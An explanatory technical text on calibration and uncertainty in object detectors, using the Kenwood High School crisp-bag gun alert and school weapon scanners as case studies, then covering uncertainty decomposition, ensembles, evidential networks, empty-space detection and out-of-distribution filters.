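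The correction subtracts the same amount, about 6.9 here, from the logit of every score. This makes it a special case of Platt scaling that shifts the logits without rescaling them.

The formula assumes that only the proportion of images containing guns has changed, and that both guns and everything else look the same to the detector in the two places. The images without guns often differ. If the calibration images showed empty corridors and the school's cameras show students with phones, umbrellas and crisp bags, the detector will raise more false alarms than the formula predicts. The new base rate may also be a guess. If one image in 10,000 contains a gun instead of one in 1,000, the score of 0.9 means a 0.09% chance of a gun, a tenth of the earlier figure.

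### The Kenwood High School alert

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, and three friends were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home after football practice. Allen's coach had given him a bag of crisps. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, a program that searches images from existing security cameras for guns, and at 7:04 p.m. it produced an alert about Allen.

The four students sued the county, the school board, Omnilert and several individuals on 17 November 2026. They allege that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has ruled on their claims. Omnilert staff reviewed the image first and approved it. The company told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun and that staff forwarded it to the school district within seconds (*Baltimore County students sue over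 AI system*).

Two district safety managers and a police sergeant then reviewed the alert and cancelled it by 7:06. Under the procedure in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), that should have ended the matter, because the district's safety department alone decides whether to call the police and other administrators receive alerts only for their awareness. But at 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first police arrived at 7:23, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

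The students said that at least six police cars came and that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four students to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. CBS News reported that the police searched only one of the four. The police found no gun.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported its findings in detail. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video on a phone, which can hide a later cancellation message. She noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had already cleared the grounds. Fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department. The investigators could not confirm that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, because the district supplied no attendance logs. They recommended reviewing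 how many people receive alerts, using the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reported that they also warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police become involved.

An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the detection on the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded that the program reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip. On either account, if the alleged rating is right, this was a hallucinated detection, and a threshold of 0.8 would not have stopped it.

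Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none, and the Banner also reported that the software does not consider race. But a detector could raise more false alarms for dark-skinned students without any input for race, just as it can be overconfident at night without any input for the time of day. Testing this would require false-alarm rates for each group.

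The alert's 90% rating does not show that the detector is miscalibrated, because a single alert cannot test calibration. A perfectly calibrated detector is wrong in one of every ten detections scored 0.9. We also know about this alert because it was wrong. Any detector that raises thousands of alerts will produce some confident errors, whether or not it is well calibrated, so finding one is almost no evidence of miscalibration.

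A short but complete record of alerts would be much more informative. If a detector were calibrated and its alerts independent, the chance that ten consecutive alerts scored at 0.9 were all false would be about one in ten billion. Interpreting the rating also requires knowing what event it is supposed to predict and which images, if any, Omnilert used to calibrate it. A 90% rating that was accurate on a test set where half the images contained guns could mean a probability below 1% at a school, where guns are much rarer.

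### What the Baltimore County record measures

The inspector general reported that the system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required alerting the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reported this as a finding that 99% of the alerts were false positives. But the inspector general's figure measures how often staff had to alert the police, which is different from how often there was no gun.

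An alert about a real gun may not require a police response, for example if the gun is in a police officer's holster. Whether a replica counts as a correct detection depends on the definition. *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, told Undark it had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns", so the company evidently counts both. A false alarm can also bring the police, as the Kenwood alert did. The PPV could therefore be higher or lower than the share of alerts that required police. Most of the alerts were probably still false, because staff who saw a gun in a student's hand would have had strong reason to call the police. Calculating the exact PPV would require a log of what each alert showed.

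A detector can flag very few harmless scenes even if 99% of its alerts are false. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. He gave no source for the figure in that interview, but it fits a total of thousands since 2023. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, while the district's own figure was over 7,000. If the program examined just one frame per second from each of 9,500 cameras for eight hours a day, it would process about 274 million frames daily. Twelve false alarms would then be one in roughly 23 million frames. The worked example's false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced some 27,000 a day.

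Even so, if the cameras caught one real gun a month, and the program found it every time, only about 0.3% of the alerts would be correct. Alerts per camera per day would be a better unit for this calculation than frames, because a student holding a crisp bag appears in many consecutive frames, which the program presumably groups into one alert. That unit would also mean more to the people who have to answer the alerts.

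### Scanners at school entrances

Baltimore City, whose school system is separate from the county's, uses a different kind of detector. Students in 27 high schools walk through Evolv scanners that check their bodies and bags for weapons. In CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, school leaders report 14,000 entries each morning, about 30% of which trigger an alert. That makes about 4,200 alerts a day, nearly all caused by laptops, cans and drink containers. The schools found no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in the next.

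At this alert rate, students would have to bring 42 detectable weapons every day for 1% of the alerts to be correct. Over a 180-day school year, the scanners would produce about 756,000 alerts. The base rate is low, but the main problem here is the false-alarm rate, which is thousands of times higher than in the gun-camera example.

The schools' chief of staff suggested that the scanners act as a deterrent, but a year without a find could also mean that hardly any students carried weapons, or that the scanners missed the weapons they did carry. The US Federal Trade Commission, which alleged that Evolv had advertised its scanners deceptively, highlighted a case in Utica, New York, where a scanner missed a student's hunting knife and the student later stabbed a classmate. Evolv settled with the agency in 2024. To separate deterrence from misses, testers would have to carry weapons through the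 scanners and count how many set off an alert.

A third type of detector raised false alarms during a recent trial at Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania. Wi-AI, a system from the company CurvePoint, looks for concealed weapons in the way bodies and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. It mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported on 18 November that the school had deactivated the system, while CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system* described the same decision as a postponed launch. CurvePoint's chief executive told TechSpot that the school had been a site for testing and evaluation, "rather than an operational deployment". The school did not yet depend on the system, and the district will get its money back.

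The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, and its superintendent said that the system was not near it. But 95% would have been a poor goal, because if one student in 10,000 carries a weapon, a detector that never raises an alert is 99.99% accurate. At the same rate of weapon carrying, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of armed students and 95% of unarmed ones raises 50 false alarms for every 1,000 students, and only about one in 500 of its alerts is correct. For rare targets, a buyer should ask for the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate separately.

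### Setting the threshold from the costs

A low PPV does not by itself prove that a detector is badly set. If misses are costly enough, many false alarms may be a fair price for one correct alert. Let $p$ be the calibrated probability that the target is present, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm, and $C_M$ the harm from a miss that an alert would have prevented. Raising an alert has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$, and staying silent has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$. An alert is therefore the cheaper choice when

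$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

A probability threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally harmful. If missing a gun is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.001. In the earlier example, where one image in a thousand contains a gun, a raw score of 0.5 corresponds to a corrected probability of 0.001, so it meets this threshold. The greater harm of a miss offsets the rarity of guns. If only one image in a million contained a gun, an alert would require a raw score of 0.999.

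Engineers without calibrated scores can still compare thresholds by counting errors on labelled data and adjusting the counts to match the expected base rate. The figures below are for 100 million frames, of which 100 show a gun. The detector in the first example uses the lower threshold.

| Threshold | Guns found | Guns missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
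| Lower | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |

Lowering the threshold finds nine more guns and adds 9,000 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if missing one gun is worse than 1,000 false alarms. The average PPV of 1% equates to only about 100 false alarms per gun. That average is misleading here because it includes the alerts the detector already raised, which are much more likely to be correct than the additional ones.

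The harm a false alarm does depends on what people do next. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missed gun counts as 10,000 units of harm, a glance at an image as 1, and an armed response to an innocent student as 1,000. Showing the image to a reviewer is then justified if the probability of a gun is above about 0.01%, but sending armed police is justified only above about 9%. Omnilert defends its design on much the same basis. It told WMAR-2 News that the system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". It pointed out that staff had cancelled the Kenwood alert within about two minutes. Baltimore County's superintendent at the time also said that the program had done what it was supposed to do. A Baltimore City schools spokesman, quoted by ArcaMax, made a similar case for Evolv, adding that ordinary metal detectors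 raise false alarms too.

The vendors can also point to weapons their detectors have found and to customers who stayed. Education Week (2026) reported that police in Nashville, Tennessee, arrested a 17-year-old student in March after an AI detector identified a loaded handgun in his backpack. After its settlement, Evolv offered 65 school districts an early exit from their contracts, and only five asked for one.

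Critics reply that this reasoning leaves out much of the harm false alarms do. The Kenwood alert did little harm while reviewers were looking at it, but far more once it reached the police as a report of a person with a weapon. Allen went into therapy, and an officer reportedly thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". A false alarm therefore carries some risk that the police shoot someone. Failures like this can matter even if they are rare. At 12 false alarms a day, a failure that happens once in 5,000 false alarms would occur about every 14 months. Frequent false alarms may also make staff slower to believe a true one.

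A missed gun is probably the worst outcome in any single case, but that doesn't establish how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more gun. That number also depends on how much harm an alert can prevent. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world. Undark found little or no evidence that such systems have prevented a school shooting.

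In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed a 16-year-old and wounded another student before shooting himself. Omnilert was running at the school but did not detect the gun because the shooter had not shown it in view of the cameras it monitored, so no threshold could have prevented the miss. He fired ten shots in 17 seconds. At Kenwood, the first officers arrived about two minutes after the dispatch time given in the students' complaint. Unless a camera captures the gun well before the first shot, police would arrive too late to stop an attack that fast, even if the alert were instant. When an alert would come too late, the $C_M$ in the formula is much smaller than the harm of the shooting, and the threshold should be higher than the vendors' argument implies.

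## Uncertainty from noisy evidence and from missing knowledge

A detector may give a pedestrian a score of 0.5 because the image is too dark or blurred for anyone to tell what it shows, or because the image is clear but unlike anything in the training data. Uncertainty from noisy or ambiguous evidence is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from what the model has not learned is called epistemic. Calibration does not distinguish them, because a calibrated 0.5 only means that half of the detections with that score are correct. The distinction matters when engineers decide what to do next, because more training images can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but only better evidence, such as a sharper image or a closer view, can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

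### Splitting the uncertainty of a score

Suppose engineers train several models for the same task. If the training data settle the answer for an input, the models should give similar probabilities. If they don't, the outputs can differ. Entropy turns this idea into numbers. For a yes-or-no question with probability $p$, it is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. If $M$ models give probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ with average $\bar{p}$, then

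$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

Researchers estimate aleatoric uncertainty with the expected entropy, which is the average uncertainty within each model. They estimate epistemic uncertainty with the remainder, the mutual information. This is zero if all the models give the same probability, and it grows as their outputs differ more.

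| Outputs of two models | Average | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

An operator who looked only at the average would treat the two cases alike. In the top row, both models have learned that such images are ambiguous, as with a blurred figure at dusk. In the bottom row, the models give opposite answers with near certainty, so the training data evidently did not determine which answer is correct.

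The formula can only detect missing knowledge that makes the models' predictions differ, so it misses errors that the models share. If both models label a zebra "horse" with probability 0.98, the total uncertainty is 0.14 bits and the mutual information is zero.

### Running several models, or one model several times

To build a deep ensemble, engineers train the same network several times from different random starting values, run every copy on each input and average the outputs. An ensemble of five needs five training runs and, when in use, about five times the memory and computation of a single network.

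Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it once training ends. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same input repeatedly. Each pass uses a slightly different network, so the outputs vary. Six passes take about six times the computation of one.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large test of both methods under distribution shift. It applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling worked well under mild distortion, but its calibration error rose sharply under strong distortion. Ensembles of ten networks did best,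 and five networks gave most of the benefit. Size alone did not explain this benefit, because single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under medium or strong distortion.

Dropout generally ranked between ensembles and temperature scaling. Variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each of the network's values, was the best method on handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on larger problems. Most methods were still highly confident when a model trained on digits received images that were not digits. The study supports ensembles as a defence against damaged images of familiar things, but offers much less support for them as a defence against unfamiliar things. It tested only classifiers, which avoid a difficulty that object detectors face.

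### Evidential networks and the objection to them

Several passes may be too slow for a car, so researchers have looked for ways to get both kinds of uncertainty from a single pass. An evidential network outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class, which works roughly like a count of the evidence for that class. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of these numbers over all classes. The numbers also define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is.

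For two classes, outputs of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give a probability of 0.5, but they differ in epistemic uncertainty. The entropy formula gives 0.28 bits for (1, 1), where every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and 0.007 bits for (50, 50), where only probabilities near 0.5 are plausible. A single pass seems to be enough to make this distinction, whereas an ensemble needs several models.

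Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, object that the second quantity isn't epistemic uncertainty at all. Epistemic uncertainty about familiar inputs should shrink towards zero as training data accumulate. They prove that a wide class of evidential training methods instead pushes the network towards a fixed target,

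$$\alpha(x) = \alpha_0 + \frac{\eta(x)}{\lambda},$$

where $\alpha_0$ is usually 1 for every class, $\eta(x)$ contains the true class probabilities for input $x$, and $\lambda$ is a setting that engineers choose before training. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula.

For an image that is truly a 50–50 case, the target with $\lambda = 0.01$ is (51, 51), whether the training set has ten thousand images or ten million. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the target is (6, 6). The estimated epistemic uncertainty rises from 0.007 to 0.058 bits and the aleatoric estimate falls from 0.99 to 0.94 bits, although the data and the image's ambiguity have not changed. Consistent with the proof, when Shen and colleagues enlarged the training set in their experiments, accuracy rose but the epistemic estimate stayed almost constant.

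The best argument for evidential networks is that they seem to work. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), which examines them critically, notes that many researchers claim leading results on tasks such as OoD detection. Shen and colleagues accept that the networks can be useful for this purpose, but attribute their success to the total of the $\alpha$ values, which tends to be large for familiar inputs and small for unfamiliar ones and can therefore serve as a familiarity score. An engineer can set a threshold on this score, but should not read it as a measure of how much the network would learn from more data.

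They also propose a repair that trains many models on random subsets of the data, then trains one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their outputs. This requires training an ensemble, but the final network still needs only one pass per input. The repaired method ranked at or near the top in tests of detecting OoD inputs and wrong answers, and its epistemic estimate did shrink with more data. On this evidence, the objection rules out the usual training methods but not evidential networks that learn from an ensemble.

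### Measuring distance from the training data

Distance-aware methods also need only one pass, but they calculate uncertainty from the network's features instead of having the network output an estimate. Features are the internal numbers from which the network makes its decision, and these methods measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, counts a deviation as larger if the training features varied little in that direction. Density estimators instead learn how common each combination of features was in training. Engineers can also use such measures to reject unfamiliar objects outright.

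| Method | Networks to train | Passes per input | Sign of missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | Networks give different outputs |
| Monte Carlo dropout, six passes | 1 | 6 | Passes give different outputs |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | Little total evidence |
| Distance-aware method | 1, plus a density estimator | 1, plus a distance calculation | Features are rare or distant |

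The extra calculation can be quick. *Query2Uncertainty* measured 0.58 milliseconds for a simple density estimator and 8.99 milliseconds for a more flexible one, both processing a batch of 300 candidate objects on a data-centre graphics processor. The slower estimator was only slightly better, so the faster one would be a reasonable choice for a car with tight time limits.

### Uncertainty about boxes

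Averaging several passes is easy for a classifier but harder for a detector, because its lists of boxes can differ in length and order from one pass to the next. Boxes that refer to the same object have to be matched before they can be averaged. For ensembles and dropout, *Query2Uncertainty* grouped nearby boxes of the same class, discarded any group with only one box, and averaged the scores and positions within each remaining group.

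This procedure can discard some of the most useful disagreement between passes. If one pass in six detects a pedestrian and the others detect nothing, the procedure deletes the pedestrian. If three passes give "pedestrian" and three give "cyclist", the procedure makes two separate groups, and neither group records the disagreement about class.

Boxes have another source of uncertainty, because a detector can be sure that a car is present but unsure how far away it is. Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Can We Trust You?*, added outputs to a detector for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. For each number that describes a box, the network predicts a value $u$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which says how far off $u$ is likely to be. With $y$ for the true value, training minimises

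$$\frac{(y-u)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2.$$

The network learns to predict variances without needing labels for them. Suppose the predicted position is off by 1 metre. A variance of 1 gives a penalty of 0.5, whereas the overconfident value 0.25 gives 1.31 and the overcautious value 4 gives 0.82. The network therefore minimises the penalty by predicting the squared error it typically makes on similar inputs. This prediction estimates aleatoric uncertainty and adds very little computation.

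The predicted variances were also miscalibrated. For cars in KITTI, a driving dataset, the average calibration error over the class score and six box values was 0.159. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.059 and isotonic regression to 0.011. But isotonic regression distorts the bell curve that the variance describes, and Feng and colleagues warn that this makes the result harder to pass on to object-tracking software. They also found that, late in training, the variances became less well calibrated while the predicted positions became more accurate.

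An ensemble of such detectors can separate the two kinds of uncertainty in position, much as entropy is used to separate them for classes. The total variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance between the predicted positions. If two detectors place a car at 10 and 12 metres, each with a variance of 0.25, the total is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, most of it epistemic.

### The 2026 benchmark for 3D detection

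*Query2Uncertainty* compared these approaches on nuScenes, a dataset of city driving with ten object classes, using one detector that takes input from six cameras and another that uses LiDAR. A detection counted as correct if its centre was close enough to the real object's centre, so small offsets on small objects mattered less than under an overlap rule. The study fitted calibrators on 40% of the validation data, tested them on the rest, and repeated the tests on data with simulated snow, fog, blur and other damage at three levels of severity.

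Ensembles and dropout did badly, although they had done well in 2019. On undamaged data, both left the camera detector slightly worse calibrated than a single uncalibrated one, and an ensemble of six reduced its mean average precision from 38.3 to 33.2. Doubling the number of ensemble members or dropout passes did not help. *Query2Uncertainty* attributes the poor results to the matching step, which merged neighbouring boxes in scenes crowded with traffic cones and barriers. The results are therefore evidence of a problem with combining boxes, and tell us little about the value of the ensemble members' predictions. The comparison on damaged data also omits both methods, although ensembles had helped classifiers most under strong distortion.

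The difference was even larger for box positions. The benchmark measures the gap between how often the true position falls within the predicted range and how often it should, averaged over confidence levels from 0% to 100%. The worst possible error is 50 points. Dropout scored 35.9 and the ensemble 28.9, compared with 4.4 for directly predicted variances. A plausible reason is that these dropout and ensemble estimates came only from the spread between passes, which is small even when every pass places a car a metre too far away.

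The benchmark's own proposal, density-aware calibration, combines a calibrator with a measure of distance. Detectors of the DETR family have a fixed number of slots, called queries, each of which may become a detection. The researchers recorded the 256 features of every query that had correctly found a training object and fitted a density estimator to them. In use, the estimator gives each new query a familiarity value $z$, measured relative to the calibration data. The temperature $T$ then becomes

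$$T(z) = T\,\bigl(1 + \gamma \tanh(s z)\bigr),$$

where $s$ is fitted on the calibration set and $\gamma$ limits the change. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the temperature can rise or fall by at most 20%. Suppose $T$ is 1.5 and the raw score is 0.9. An object of average familiarity gets 0.81, and even the least familiar object imaginable gets at least 0.77. This version can make scores a little more cautious, but it will not stop a hallucinated detection.

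A second version applies isotonic regression to a weighted sum of the score and the familiarity value. The table gives its detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), in points, when each class has its own calibrator.

| Test data | Uncalibrated | Isotonic | Density-aware isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, undamaged | 8.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Camera, damaged | 13.0 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| LiDAR, undamaged | 15.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
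| LiDAR, damaged | 22.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Camera, fitted in Boston and tested in Singapore | 10.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

*Query2Uncertainty* describes ordinary post-hoc calibration on damaged data as close to no calibration. That is fair for the camera detector with one calibrator for all ten classes, where the error was still 12.0. With one calibrator per class, ordinary isotonic regression removed nearly half the error, and adding density helped only a little more. The effect of density also varied with the type of damage. For the camera detector, the density-aware version reduced the error from 8.4 to 6.5 points in darkness but increased it from 5.9 to 6.9 in fog. The results for the move from Boston to Singapore are more encouraging, partly because they test a real change of place, although they cover only one pair of cities.

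### Whether the two kinds can be separated

The two numbers that the entropy formula produces do not necessarily measure different things. A model may output 0.5 simply because it has had little relevant training. If every model in an ensemble does this, the formula wrongly attributes the uncertainty to noise in the image rather than to missing knowledge.

*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) proposes a strict test for this problem. Changing one kind of uncertainty in an experiment should leave the estimate of the other unchanged. Otherwise, engineers could not safely use the estimates to decide whether to collect more data or buy a better sensor.

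*Position* (2025), which mainly concerns language models, argues that uncertainty cannot be split exactly into aleatoric (from noisy evidence) and epistemic (from missing knowledge). It cites results in which aleatoric estimates detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as epistemic ones, and epistemic estimates predicted disagreement between human annotators as well as aleatoric ones. The paper recommends starting from the task, such as deciding when to abstain, and choosing the estimate that works best for it, regardless of its label.

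Others think a better choice of estimates could still separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that the Mahalanobis distance reflected epistemic uncertainty but did not correlate with disagreement among annotators. Its correlation with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty was only 0.15, so the two might serve as nearly independent estimates. *Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression* (2024) suggests collecting more data wherever uncertainty is high and retraining. Any uncertainty that disappears was epistemic, and what remains is taken as aleatoric.

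Retraining comes closest to the definition, but its result comes long after the alert, and it is hard to apply to guns or missiles because new images of them are scarce. The dispute matters less to a reviewer who only needs to know which alerts to distrust, because the total uncertainty is enough for that. An engineer deciding whether to spend a budget on labelling or on cameras needs to know how much uncertainty comes from noisy evidence and how much from missing knowledge, and none of the current estimates of that split seems safe to rely on alone.

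### Regions where the detector reports nothing

All the uncertainty estimates so far apply only to boxes the detector has drawn. Where it draws no box, as with the giraffe behind the fence, there is no score, entropy or variance. This is a serious gap for a car, because its planning software needs an estimate of how likely the road ahead is to be clear. Ensembles do not fill this gap if the matching step discards objects that only one member detected.

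*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* fills the gap by changing what the network predicts. Instead of scoring separate candidates, the network produces an intensity map, which gives the expected density of object centres at every point in the image. Adding up the intensity over a region $A$ gives the expected number of centres in it, $\Lambda(A)$. If the centres follow a Poisson process, the standard model for points scattered independently, the probability that the region contains none is

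$$P(A \text{ is empty}) = e^{-\Lambda(A)}.$$

An expected count of 0.05 gives a 95% chance that the region is empty, and an expected count of 0.7 gives about 50%. The training loss for the map is the total intensity over the image minus the sum of the logarithms of the intensity at the real centres. Intensity anywhere adds to the first term, and only intensity at real centres is offset by the second, so the network also has to learn about empty space.

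An alternative is segmentation, in which a network gives every pixel a probability of being road. Treating the pixels as independent and multiplying their probabilities can make the probability that a whole region is road far too low. For example, 1,000 pixels at 0.999 each give only 37%. For random regions of 1,000 pixels on Cityscapes, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.22 for one segmentation network and 0.003 for the same architecture with an intensity map.

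The second figure is less impressive than it looks. If a Cityscapes image of about 2 million pixels contained 20 objects, a random region of that size would include an object's centre only about 1% of the time. A model that gave every region a 99% chance of being empty would then be close to calibrated but useless, like the classifier that scored every chest X-ray 0.02. The intensity model did better because its probabilities varied and stayed fairly close to the observed frequencies, with some error in the middle of the range.

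A region that contains no object's centre can still be blocked, for example by the front of a lorry whose centre lies outside it. A stricter version of the method therefore also predicts each object's width and height and calculates the probability that no box overlaps the region. This probability is more relevant to driving but harder to estimate accurately. With the same architecture and region size, the error was 0.08 on Cityscapes and 0.15 on drone images.

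The method is also somewhat less accurate and slower than Faster R-CNN. Its three versions had a mean average precision between 49.4 and 55.5 on Cityscapes, compared with 59.3 for Faster R-CNN. One version processed 16 images per second, while a Faster R-CNN of similar size processed 29. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* attributes the lower accuracy to the fact that the method has not had the years of refinement that standard detectors have.

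More fundamentally, the intensity map estimates only aleatoric uncertainty, and the paper proposes combining it with methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty. The network also learns from labels for known classes, so "empty" means only that no objects of those classes are present. If its training labels covered only vehicles and people, it could assign a high probability that a road is clear when there are sheep on it.

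## Recognising unfamiliar objects and training against hallucinated detections

A driving detector that was not trained on sheep may miss one, or may label it "pedestrian" with a high confidence score. The two main defences against the false label are to add a filter that rejects detections unlike the training data, and to train the detector itself to ignore objects outside its classes. Both remove many false detections, but they also create a new danger, because an object outside the known classes may still be something the car has to avoid.

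### How an OoD filter works

An out-of-distribution (OoD) filter runs after the detector. For each box $b$ in an image $I$, it computes a score $g(b, I)$ that should be high for unfamiliar objects. If the score is below a threshold $\tau$, the detection keeps its label; otherwise, the filter changes the label to "OoD".

Engineers usually set $\tau$ so that 95% of the detections on in-distribution (ID) images keep their labels. To test the filter, they run the detector on images that contain no known objects, where every detection is false, and measure what share of those detections keep their labels. This share is the FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. "Positive" means accepted as familiar, so a lower FPR95 is better. If the detector draws 200 boxes on such images and the filter accepts 120 of them, the FPR95 is 60%. A filter that accepted detections at random would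 have an FPR95 of 95%.

The 5% of familiar detections that the filter rejects can matter more than the FPR95, because foreign objects are usually rare. Suppose a car's detector makes 10,000 detections, ten of them of foreign objects. A filter with an FPR95 of 60% rejects four of the ten, along with about 500 of the 9,990 familiar ones. If the car's software deletes everything the filter rejects, it loses about 500 familiar detections, most of them probably real vehicles and people, to remove four false ones. The loss is much smaller if the software keeps the box and treats only the class label as unreliable.

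### What the different filters measure

The simplest filter uses the maximum softmax probability, the highest probability the detector gives any class, and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity. It does not catch a zebra that the detector confidently labels "horse". The energy filter uses the raw outputs $f_k$ instead:

$$E = T \ln \sum_k e^{f_k/T},$$

where $T$ is a constant, often 1, and a low $E$ suggests an unfamiliar object. In the earlier example, raw outputs of 5, 1 and 0 gave "horse" the same probability of 0.98 as outputs of −5, −9 and −10. Their energies are 5.02 and −4.98, so this filter can tell when the support for every class is weak. It doesn't help if the zebra's stripes and legs give "horse" strong support.

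Other filters use the detector's features. The Mahalanobis filter measures the distance from an object's features $z$ to the nearest class average $\mu_c$:

$$\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c),$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary within the classes. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each squared deviation by that feature's variance. A deviation of 2 then adds 1 to the total when the variance is 4, but 16 when the variance is 0.25.

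The k-nearest-neighbours (kNN) filter stores features from the training data and measures the distance from a new object's features to the $k$-th closest stored example. Unlike the Mahalanobis filter, it does not assume that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud. A box abstraction monitor (BAM) groups the stored features into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of every feature in each cluster. Each cluster's ranges form a "box" in feature space, unrelated to the boxes drawn on the image. The monitor treats an object as unfamiliar if its features fall outside all the clusters' boxes.

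VOS and SAFE add a training step, but neither needs pictures of unfamiliar objects. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class, draws artificial examples from its low-probability edges, and trains the detector to separate these from real examples by their energy. SAFE (sensitivity-aware features) trains a small network to tell ordinary images from slightly distorted ones, using the outputs of a few layers that respond strongly to unusual inputs. This is done on the assumption that unfamiliar objects affect those layers in much the same way as the distortions.

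He, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared several filters on two YOLO detectors in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* and in the longer version of the study that counted 701 false detections on unfamiliar objects. One detector had learned the classes of the driving dataset BDD100K, and the other had learned the 20 everyday classes of PASCAL-VOC, such as people, birds, cats and chairs. The table gives the FPR95 on unfamiliar objects that resemble the known classes, measured after both detectors had the extra training described below.

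| Filter | What it measures | Driving | Everyday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Highest class probability | 87% | 76% |
| Energy | Total support for the known classes | 88% | 91% |
| Mahalanobis | Distance to the nearest class average | 76% | 67% |
| BAM | Whether features fall outside recorded ranges | 78% | 49% |
| kNN | Distance to the closest training examples | 70% | 57% |

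Filters that use features did better here than those that use the detector's outputs. Energy had the worst result in both columns, despite its advantage in the example above. Even the best filter let through about half of the false detections for the everyday classes and 70% for driving. On objects quite unlike the known classes, which we might expect to be easier to filter, the lowest rates were 60% and 67%. The kNN filter added only 0.3 milliseconds of delay and 4 megabytes of memory, so a car could easily run it.

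### Known objects in the "unfamiliar" test images

Some of the poor results in older studies came from faulty test images. VOS introduced a set of out-of-distribution (OoD) images that later papers, including those on SAFE and BAM, reused. The images were supposed to contain none of the classes the detector was trained on, but some did, so correctly detecting a car, for example, counted as a hallucination.

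He and colleagues checked 1,852 of these images with a detector that recognises more than 500 categories and found known objects in 104. Such objects made up 12.75% of the everyday detector's supposed hallucinations and 13.77% of the driving detector's. Removing the faulty images lowered FPR95 by 9.85 points for the everyday classes and 5.58 points for driving.

A calculation shows why the effect is about this large. Suppose 13 of 100 "false" detections are really of known objects. A filter that works as intended accepts about 12 of those 13. If it also accepts half of the other 87, its measured FPR95 is about 56%, although the true figure is 50%. The correction is worth making, but it doesn't explain most of the filters' errors.

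The opposite fault occurs in the images that engineers use to set the threshold. About 17% of the BDD100K images and 9% of the PASCAL-VOC images contained at least one object outside the known classes. If the detector mislabels a camel in such an image, the false detection counts among the 95% that the filter should accept. This loosens the threshold, so more unfamiliar objects pass the filter.

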